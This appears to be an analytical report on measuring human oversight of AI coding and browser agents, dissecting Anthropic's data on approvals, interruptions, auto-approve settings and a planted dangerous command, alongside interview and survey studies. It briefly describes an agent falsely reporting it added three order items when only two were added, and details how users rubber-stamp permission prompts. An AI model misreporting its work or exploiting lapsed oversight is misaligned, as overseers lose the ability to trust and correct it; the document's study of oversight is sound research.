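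The share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% in the consequential tier to 21% in the high-stakes tier, while the share who adapted the output fell from 60% to 52%. Shao and colleagues first describe these users as scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but later warn that the change may weaken human oversight where it matters most. Both interpretations are possible, since someone who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be checking for a mistake or may simply want to understand it before signing.

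### Forced answers and overstated problems

If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running, where Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report problems in conversations that went well. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "not applicable" option or to filter out irrelevant conversations first.

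Claude also tends to describe problems too harshly. Its instructions for naming clusters slightly favor names that make harmful behavior clear, which helps Anthropic find real misuse but also puts harmless conversations under those names. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats can become "overconfidence". Anthropic's original test of the tool found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but it covered only what conversations were about, which is easier to judge than whether Claude behaved badly or how a user felt.

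Shao and colleagues first had Claude classify whether a conversation contained any friction, meaning a misunderstanding, error or other difficulty. They prompted it for details only if it did, so Claude didn't have to describe friction in every conversation. Claude labeled 49.7% of conversations as containing friction. This shouldn't be taken as the share that went badly, because the definition is broad enough to include a user clarifying a vague request, and Claude's tendency to report minor issues may have raised the figure further.

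The Oxford group studied users' feelings, where these problems are probably worse. Anthropic reported early results in which users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. Claude judged both its own behavior and the user's mood from the same text, so the links between them may be inflated in the same way as the link between expertise and success. The user's mood could also affect Claude's behavior, for example if Claude is warmer to people who are already cheerful.

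### Public sessions linked to code

Anyone can read the transcripts in *SWE-chat*, unlike Anthropic's data. They come from developers who installed an open-source tool from the company Entire and chose to share their sessions in public repositories. The tool saves conversations with coding agents alongside the code. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. About 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository. The contributors are early adopters of a new tool, and none of the sessions show work on a company's private code.

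Linking sessions to commits gives researchers a record of which lines the developer kept. It also leaves out some of the worst sessions. If a developer abandons everything the agent wrote, the session log is never committed and doesn't reach the dataset. A language model rated the success of the captured sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If a share *a* of all sessions is missing for this reason, and each deserves a score of zero, the true average is

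> (1 − a) × 73.2

With 20% missing, the average falls to 58.6.

Even when commits show which code people kept, it can be hard to tell why they kept it. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of all the code it produced survived, compared with 56% where the agent and the developer both contributed. SWE-chat suggests that the agent's code may have suited the request better, or that users may have looked at it less carefully. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation, finding 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents and 0.15 in mixed ones. But the two groups may also have been working on different kinds of project.

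With public transcripts, researchers can measure the judge's errors. Two researchers independently labeled each of 90 prompts by its main purpose, such as debugging or writing new code, and agreed on 76% of them. The best language model matched 76% of the researchers' final labels on a set of 100. The model did about as well as could be expected on this question, because even people often can't tell what a short message is for. It labeled almost a third of all prompts in the dataset "other".

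The model did worse at recognising when users were pushing back on the agent's work. Here the two researchers agreed on 94% of prompts, but the model that labeled the full dataset matched the final labels on only 79%. A more accurate one was available but cost much more. Errors like these don't average out in a large sample. If users truly push back after a share *p* of prompts, and the judge is wrong about a share *e* of both kinds of prompt, it reports

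> p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If p is 30% and e is 21%, the reported share is about 38%, no matter how many prompts the judge reads. SWE-chat doesn't draw firm conclusions from these labels and recommends further checks before anyone relies on them.

### Programmers who labeled their own sessions

Before coding agents were common, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Copilot's telemetry recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed alternatives. It did not record what the programmers were thinking between these events, so the researchers asked them directly.

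Each participant spent up to 20 minutes on a programming task while the software recorded the screen. Immediately afterwards, they watched the recording, which was split into short segments wherever the telemetry had logged an event. They labeled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as checking a suggestion, writing new code or waiting for Copilot, or wrote their own description.

Checking suggestions took up 22% of the average session, more than any other activity. Participants accepted 34% of suggestions, but acceptance did not always mean approval. Mozannar and colleagues found 61 segments in which programmers said they had accepted code without fully checking it and planned to look at it later. Some wanted to see it with the editor's colour highlighting, and others wanted to see a whole series of suggestions before judging it. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had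 accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

Both kinds of acceptance look identical in the telemetry. An analyst who took every acceptance as a sign of trust, or a quick one as carelessness, would have misread the programmers who accepted a suggestion to check it later. A later edit is a clue, but programmers never edited almost half of the suggestions they put off checking, and an analyst can't tell from the log whether those suggestions turned out to be correct or the programmers forgot about them.

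Participants may also have used the same label for different things, and each segment could have only one label even if the programmer did two things. Participants answered "I don't know" for 353 of 3,490 segments, mostly because the recording was unclear or the segment was too short. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, so they may have spent more time checking than regular users would. The 12 activities would also need revising for today's agents, which can work for long stretches while the user does something else.

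### What asking users disturbs

Asking users at the moment of use links an action most precisely to the reason for it. A coding agent could occasionally follow an approval with a question such as "Did you read this command?" The user would still remember, and the answer would be logged next to the approval. But the question interrupts the work and reminds people to check, which may change how they treat the next request. Users in the greatest hurry are also the most likely to dismiss it. A company could measure the effect on later behavior by asking a random subset of users and comparing what they do afterward with what everyone else does.

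Users can say what they want during a conversation, but they may not yet know whether they got it. In a study of conversations that could undermine people's control over their own lives, Anthropic found that users tended to rate these conversations well at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. A rating button beside each answer would mostly collect opinions formed before users had acted on the answer.

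Interviews and surveys don't interfere with the work, and they can reveal what happened outside the tool, such as why someone needed a script or whether their team used it. However, people asked a week later may give a sensible reason for something they did out of habit, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to respondents' Claude usage and found that those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work. Such a survey reveals people's general attitudes, but not what they were trying to do in a particular session.

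Labeling a recording afterwards helps people remember and doesn't interrupt them while they work. But it requires recording their screens, and people who know they are being recorded may check more carefully than usual. It is also slow. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, a task that took 12 minutes on average needed an hour-long appointment, and the researchers kept tasks short so that participants could remember what they had been thinking. An agent session lasting several hours would be much harder to label from memory. Researchers could instead replay a few randomly chosen moments from it, such as three approvals and three corrections, but they would lose the sequence that connects those moments.

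None of these methods has to cover every session. A company could ask a random sample of users about their goal when they start, then ask a week later whether they used the result. Researchers could check the judge's guess about intent against the first answer. The second would tell them whether the result was used, which neither judged nor verified success measures. People who had abandoned the work might be less likely to reply, so the company would need to follow up with some of the people who didn't reply before treating the answers as typical.

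## Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code as evidence of oversight

Researchers can use a coding agent's logs to study how people control it without surveying them. The logs record when users approve or refuse an action before it runs, and when they interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic measured both in Claude Code in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Experienced users were less likely than newer ones to approve actions individually and more likely to interrupt, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they actively monitor the agent. But users who pay less attention as they get used to an agent could produce the same figures.

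### What each kind of log can link

Anthropic can link Claude Code requests to sessions and sessions to accounts. Its researchers therefore know how many sessions a user has had, how long Claude worked in each turn and whether the user interrupted it. These data cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

The public API covers thousands of customers and a wider range of work, from customer service to financial trading. For each tool call, Claude can read the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and judge whether a person seems to be involved. But Anthropic can't reliably connect one call to the next, so it can't see whether someone later stops the agent or how long that person has used agents. Only the Claude Code data can therefore show how behavior varies with experience.

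In both datasets, Claude supplies the labels that need judgement, such as how complex a task is or why a user interrupted. Privacy rules prevent researchers from reading customers' conversations to check these labels, as with Anthropic Insights.

### The case for active monitoring

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before every action by default, but full auto-approve let it run without prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

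Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. A long turn shows only that nobody stopped Claude while it was working, not whether the user was watching.

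According to Anthropic, new users who check each action before it runs rarely need to interrupt, because they can object at the prompt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In its study, Anthropic wrote cautiously that this pattern "indicates some form of active monitoring". It was more definite a month later, when it wrote "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved" in a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency.

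For that to be true, the same people must change how they work as they gain experience, and those who switch off the prompts must be the ones who interrupt. Their interruptions must also come from watching for mistakes and be frequent enough to make up for the refusals users no longer give at prompts. Each of these assumptions remains uncertain given the published figures.

### Changing users

Each of the study's figures is an average over users who had reached a given number of sessions. The study includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included. Most newcomers don't use a coding agent that much, so the figures for 50 and 750 sessions describe rather different groups.

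Suppose there are two types of user, and neither ever changes. The first type auto-approves 15% of sessions and the second type 50%. If the second type makes up 15% of newcomers, the average among newcomers is

> 0.85 × 15% + 0.15 × 50% ≈ 20%

Many users of the first type then drift away, until the second type makes up 75% of those who remain. The average is now

> 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 50% ≈ 41%

The same thing can happen with interruptions. If the first type interrupts 4% of turns and the second type 10%, the average rises from 4.9% to 8.5%. Both results are close to what Anthropic found, but nobody in this example has learned to trust Claude or changed how they supervise it.

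This example requires strong selection. The share of users of the second type would grow that much only if they were 17 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. If they were only three times as likely, the average auto-approve rate would rise to 27%, an increase about a third as large as the one in the data.

Less selection is needed if the two types of user differ more. Auto-approve is a setting, so many people probably use it nearly always or hardly ever. If one type auto-approves 10% of sessions and the other 90%, the second type needs to be only a little over four times as likely to stay for the average to rise from 20% to 41%. That seems possible, especially because people who don't have to answer prompts can run several agents at once, which adds sessions faster. Some users very likely did change their habits, but a change in who uses Claude Code could easily account for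 much of the rise.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking everyone who eventually reached 750 sessions and comparing those users' first 50 sessions with their latest 50. In this example, the comparison would show no change. The study's main text reports no such within-user comparison.

Anthropic suggests that a change in who uses Claude Code may explain another of its results. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one in 200 turns by heavy users lasts more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's turns do. If heavy users account for a fifth of all turns, one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers reduce the heavy users' share to a tenth, the percentile falls, even though the heavy users are working as before.

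### Who interrupts, and how often they could

Anthropic reports the share of sessions that use auto-approve and the share of turns that users interrupt, each averaged across users with a given level of experience. These averages don't show whether the same people do both. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approve and nobody interrupts them, while users who approve each action interrupt 15% of their turns. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%. The 40% and 9% match Anthropic's figures, but the auto-approved sessions have no visible oversight. Anthropic's account, in which the same people do both, is more plausible because people have less need to interrupt an agent that keeps asking for permission. Anthropic could test it by reporting the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

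To show that oversight has moved without decreasing, Anthropic would need to count both refusals and interruptions, but the study gives no refusal rates. A user who dislikes a proposed command can refuse it at the prompt, but with prompts switched off, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. If newer users refuse an action in 6% of turns and interrupt in another 5%, they step in during 11% of turns, which is more often than an experienced user who has switched off prompts and interrupts in 9% of turns.

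Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If newer users' turns last one minute on average and experienced users' turns last two, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn equal about 5% and 4.5% per minute. Anthropic reports turn lengths only for all users together, so it is unclear whether experienced users interrupt more often per minute of Claude's work.

### Harder tasks, default settings and slow responses

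Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. This is plausible, since users in its sample of 500,000 sessions interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. If Claude also makes more mistakes on harder tasks, interruptions can rise while oversight gets worse. Suppose Claude goes wrong in 10% of newer users' turns and 30% of experienced users' turns, and every interruption responds to a real mistake. Newer users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would catch half of the mistakes, while experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would catch less than a third.

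Comparing newer and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would help, and Anthropic has labels for both experience and complexity. Anthropic would still need to know how often Claude made mistakes.

The default setting may also have contributed to the rise in auto-approval. Everyone started with prompts switched on, so auto-approval could only increase. Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the first day but taken a few weeks to find the setting. Anthropic also mentions this possibility.

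A later product change could help test whether the earlier rise in interruptions had more to do with the auto-approve setting than with users' experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 an automated check replaced the user as the default way of deciding which actions may run. If people who joined after the change interrupt about 9% of turns from the start, the setting probably mattered more. The comparison would be imperfect because the automated check can block actions that full auto-approve would have allowed, and because the models had also changed.

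Some interruptions have little to do with Claude's work being wrong. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, and these were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
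| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first group clearly contains corrections, and it also includes users who remembered something they had left out of their request. Someone who stops a frozen agent has noticed that it is frozen, but may not have looked at the code it wrote.

Slow responses probably can't explain the whole rise. If they caused 17% of experienced users' interruptions, removing those interruptions would lower the rate from 9% to about 7.5%, which is still above 5%. But the published breakdown combines all users, and slowness may be a more common reason for interrupting among people who run long tasks.

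Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, according to Anthropic's submission to NIST. It does so more often than users interrupt it. These pauses let users correct misunderstandings, but they depend on Claude recognising that it is unsure, so a user who only answers Claude's questions will miss the mistakes it makes confidently.

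It is also hard to say what trend would have counted as evidence of weaker oversight. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as staff granting more autonomy and getting better results, but presents the rise in interruptions among users as active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, because the groups are different and one figure is per session while the other is per turn. But if more and less intervention can both be good signs, neither is strong evidence of oversight without a measure of how often Claude needed correcting.

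### Human involvement on the API

Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies build on its API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It can't check the second explanation because the API logs don't show how experienced users are.

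The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none and rarely made the opposite mistake. If a fifth of the calls labeled as involving a human did not, the true share would be

> 0.73 × 0.8 ≈ 58%

By contrast, the log understates human involvement when people review work outside it. An insurance company's agent might draft letters with no person in the conversation, and an employee might read each letter before it goes out. Claude would correctly find no human around the tool call, despite this review. If people later review the results of a third of the remaining 42% of calls, the share with human involvement at some point rises back to about 72%. The 73% figure is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the log, but overall human involvement could be higher or lower.

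A share of tool calls is also different from a share of agents. Suppose one supervised programming agent makes 730 calls on a large project, and 90 unsupervised agents make three calls each to send meeting reminders. A person is involved in 73% of the calls but supervises only one of the 91 agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample and often involves long sequences of file edits, so this kind of work heavily influences the 73%. The sample also includes security tests and other evaluations, which Anthropic can't reliably tell apart from real use.

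### What developers say they do

Interviews can show what people were doing while an agent worked. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly for professional work. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked, and when developers did look, they skimmed.

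The developers also did things that Anthropic's counts of approvals and interruptions would miss. Before starting, they wrote instructions for the agent, listed commands it must not run, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards they read the changes or ran tests. One said he approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

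These accounts support Anthropic's view that people can oversee an agent without approving each action, but they don't show that people replace approvals with active monitoring. They also suggest how someone who isn't watching might still interrupt. Several developers took an unusually long run as a sign that the agent had gone wrong. One found it hard to redirect an agent mid-task, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In a log, stopping the agent this way would look like an interruption by an attentive user.

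The reviews after the run had weaknesses too. Many developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed the agent had followed its plan. Some trusted the agent most when it used a programming library they didn't know, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were experienced with agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the period Anthropic studied. Dhanorkar and colleagues think monitoring was rare partly because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People may watch more closely when an agent works for 45 minutes, or they may be even more likely to do something else.

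*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that covers more people and newer agents. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a subsequent survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. This fits Anthropic's account better than the earlier interviews did. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and at least ten people must have given both answers, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. These people may watch some tasks and not others, or interrupt only when something catches their attention.

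The survey also shows why a long record of approvals is hard to interpret. About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said that after seeing many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another described approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, and that software should not treat it as evidence of what a user wants approved in future.

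The same could apply to switching prompts off. Some people do it because they trust the agent or have confined it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and others because they are tired of clicking. One interviewee who sometimes bypassed permissions described his approach as crossing his fingers. All of these people would fall in the same 40% in Anthropic's logs.

The survey's volunteers, recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, may have stronger views about permissions than most users. Their answers are also self-reported. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The researchers think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful. They did not observe anyone's behavior or compare newer users with experienced ones, so the survey can't show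 how much of the trend in Anthropic's data comes from fatigue.

### Watching an agent and noticing its mistakes

Even a user who watches an agent closely may miss its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch the browser live and take control at any time. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a restaurant order, although the browser showed only two.

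The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than participants using the old display were. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the results suggest that neither speed nor confidence should be treated as a sign of good oversight. They also help explain why interruptions are a poor proxy for oversight, since people interrupt to correct only the mistakes they notice.

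### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues from its study that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. In its submission to NIST, it adds that an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so approving each one would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and users would start clicking through the prompts without reading them. Anthropic would keep individual approval as a backstop but put more weight on reviewing plans, having the agent ask when it is unsure, and flagging actions that are hard to undo.

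The case against blanket approval requirements is fairly strong even without the data on interruptions from Anthropic, which sells coding agents and benefits if people can use them with fewer interruptions. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study describe the fatigue that Anthropic warns about, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, though he worries that automated checks may miss malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

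Asking people to approve every action is a weak safeguard, but some alternatives may be weaker. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and some could write rules in advance. The rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond what the agent should have done than either of the other methods, perhaps partly because people who could write rules mostly chose to be asked each time. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

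In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that constantly approving actions wears people out, but they are much more pessimistic about letting users step back. They argue that oversight takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, and that people lose all of these when an agent does the work for them. As the agent improves, its overseer gets less practice and is unprepared when it makes a rare but serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may then train agents on the approvals of inattentive users, which would reward plans that are easy to skim and explanations that merely sound confident.

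On this view, the experienced users who let Claude Code run may be losing the ability to oversee it. The logs can't rule this out, but they don't support it over Anthropic's account either. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots or people's own reports, and one study measured brain activity in people writing essays. They also draw on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, which did not follow anyone over time. This evidence makes a decline in oversight plausible, but it doesn't measure whether people catch fewer mistakes after a year of using coding agents than they did at first.

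Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Developers who divide work into small, testable pieces have already adapted to some extent.

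Neither side wants people to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues propose limits on what an agent may do alone, explicit checks before consequential actions, and review of finished work in batches. In Anthropic's API sample, Claude judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible. If an agent needed approval only for these, it would ask about four times in 500 actions, and a user might well read all four requests. However, the software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and Anthropic acknowledges that this often depends on information the model doesn't have. These prompts would also miss slower damage, such as an unnoticed security flaw in code that anyone could reverse.

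They differ more on what should replace blanket approval. Anthropic's standard is that people should be able to monitor and intervene effectively. A regulator who checked only for a stop button and a live display would have passed the browser agent whose users got the aquarium question wrong. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to measure how well people oversee agents, for example by checking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, or by planting known errors in an agent's work. They also want breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They recognise that measuring people in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing agents any better.

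A rule could combine the two positions by letting companies choose how people oversee agents, while requiring evidence that those people catch serious mistakes. It would not impose the prompts that Anthropic objects to. It would also require more than a count of interruptions, which could rise simply because an agent froze more often.

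## A planted dangerous command compared with everyday approval records

A regulator who wants evidence that people catch an agent's serious mistakes needs a detection rate, but usage logs supply only an approval rate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and that about 86% of paid testers in a controlled study approved a clearly dangerous command. The 97% figure doesn't corroborate the study's result, because it would be much the same whether users caught every dangerous command or hardly any.

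### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Let d be the share of prompts that a user should refuse, s the detection rate, and f the rate at which the user refuses harmless prompts. Then

> refusal rate = d × s + (1 − d) × f

The logs contain only the left-hand side, the 3% refusal rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A million prompts then include 1,000 dangerous ones, and users refuse 30,000 prompts in total. If they catch every dangerous command (s = 100%), the other 29,000 refusals are of harmless prompts, and f is about 2.90%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, they refuse 136 dangerous prompts and 29,864 harmless ones, and f is about 2.99%. Both groups of users approve 97% of prompts, so their approval rates can't distinguish them.

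A refusal rate limits the possible detection rate when dangerous requests are common. If users should refuse 10% of prompts but refuse only 3%, they catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. But Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and if fewer than 3% are dangerous, a 3% refusal rate is consistent with any detection rate from 0% to 100%.

An analyst could look for dangerous commands that users missed by checking a sample of approved prompts. In the example with 13.6% detection, users approve 864 dangerous commands among 970,000 approvals, or about 9 in every 10,000. In a sample of 10,000, an LLM judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless commands as dangerous would flag about 100 harmless ones along with those 9. Experts would have to sort them, often without knowing enough about the user's project to say whether deleting a folder was a mistake.

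The approval rate also depends on which commands reach the user. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

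Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30. She then writes a rule that automatically approves 500 of the harmless commands she had been approving by hand. She now sees 500 prompts and refuses the same 30, so her approval rate falls from 97% to 94%, although she is no more careful than before. If her rule also lets a dangerous command through, the approval rate doesn't include that command.

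Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, which would mean that refusals have fallen from 7% to 3% of prompts. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have asked for fewer things they disliked, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed. We can't separate these explanations using the logs without some measure of how many requests deserved refusal.

### Why users reject more plans

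Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans but 3% of individual prompts, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That is probably right, since someone who clicked "yes" by reflex would approve plans too. Repetition may partly explain the difference. Users probably see far more prompts than plans, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated.

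Still, the 39% rejection rate isn't a detection rate either, because users may reject a safe plan just to ask for a change when it isn't what they had in mind. If half of all plans need changing and users reject 5% of the good ones, they catch 73% of the plans that need changing. If only 10% need changing, users must be rejecting at least 32% of the good ones.

Plans and prompts are also different units. A task may have one plan and dozens of prompts. If a user refuses each prompt with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in a task with 16 prompts is

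> 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

This matches the rejection rate for plans. Real refusals probably cluster in a few bad sessions, which would lower the figure, but comparing 39% with 3% makes users look more passive about prompts than comparing rates per task would.

### The planted command

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and worked in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody could have learned from an earlier one to expect a trap. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11.5% to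 15.7%.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, and the 13.6% is hard to interpret without that. As Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out, a reviewer who rejects everything appears to have perfect detection. They recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses, using a standard index of sensitivity:

> sensitivity = z(s) − z(f)

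Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity index is 0 if a reviewer refuses dangerous and harmless requests equally often, and it rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart. For Anthropic's testers, the index was about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as users do in production, but only about 0.2 if they refused 10%. In the 10% case, the danger may have had little influence on many of the 143 refusals.

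### Did testers become less careful during a session?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer. Fatigue or habit could well explain the decline, given what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues.

However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the planted command appeared. Suppose it appeared after 30 minutes in every session. A tester who read each prompt carefully might have answered 20 by then, while one who clicked through them might have answered 60. The testers who had answered more than 50 prompts would mostly be people who had clicked quickly from the start.

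A difference between testers could produce the whole decline. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and quick ones refuse 5%, however long they have been working. If 80% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, their refusal rate is

> 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

If everyone who sees the planted command after 50 prompts is quick, the rate in that group is 5%, even though nobody in this example has become tired. The split would have to be very sharp to explain the whole decline, so fatigue probably accounts for some of it, but the published figures don't show how much.

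The estimate for long sessions may also be imprecise, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group. If 100 testers encountered the command after 50 prompts, a 5% refusal rate would be five people, and the confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%.

Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning each tester a prompt number for the planted command, such as the 5th or the 60th, before the session began. They would also have to ensure that every tester reached the assigned prompt. Otherwise, testers who finished early or worked slowly would be missing from the later groups, and the same problem would return.

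### Would users do better on their own projects?

Several features of the study probably made the testers less careful than ordinary users. They were not working in their own code, so they may not have known which files mattered. A developer who sees a command to delete a folder called "data" in her own project knows whether it holds a week of work or some temporary files. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and had presumably come to finish a coding task and get paid. Some may have noticed that the command was dangerous but approved it because they thought it could do no real harm in a test environment.

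Participants knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. This could have made them more careful, or it could have reassured them that the vendor had made the environment safe, so the overall effect is unclear.

Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous but doesn't list them. Many harmful requests are harder to recognise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Users would probably catch fewer of these commands than of the obvious ones Anthropic planted.

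Replacing only the text of the prompt may have made the command easier or harder to catch. If Claude had just said it was about to run some tests, an attentive tester might notice that a command to erase a disk didn't fit. But a tester who read Claude's explanations and not the commands would have had no warning. In real use, an agent about to do something harmful may well explain why it thinks the step is necessary, which gives the user something to object to.

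It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic's post calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers. A professional website tester may not recognize a destructive shell command.

Some of these biases would raise the catch rate and others would lower it, and nobody has measured their size, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often real users catch dangerous commands. The study does show that people can see a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt and still approve it most of the time. A company therefore can't treat a prompt, or a record that someone answered it, as evidence that anyone would have stopped a bad action.

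### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

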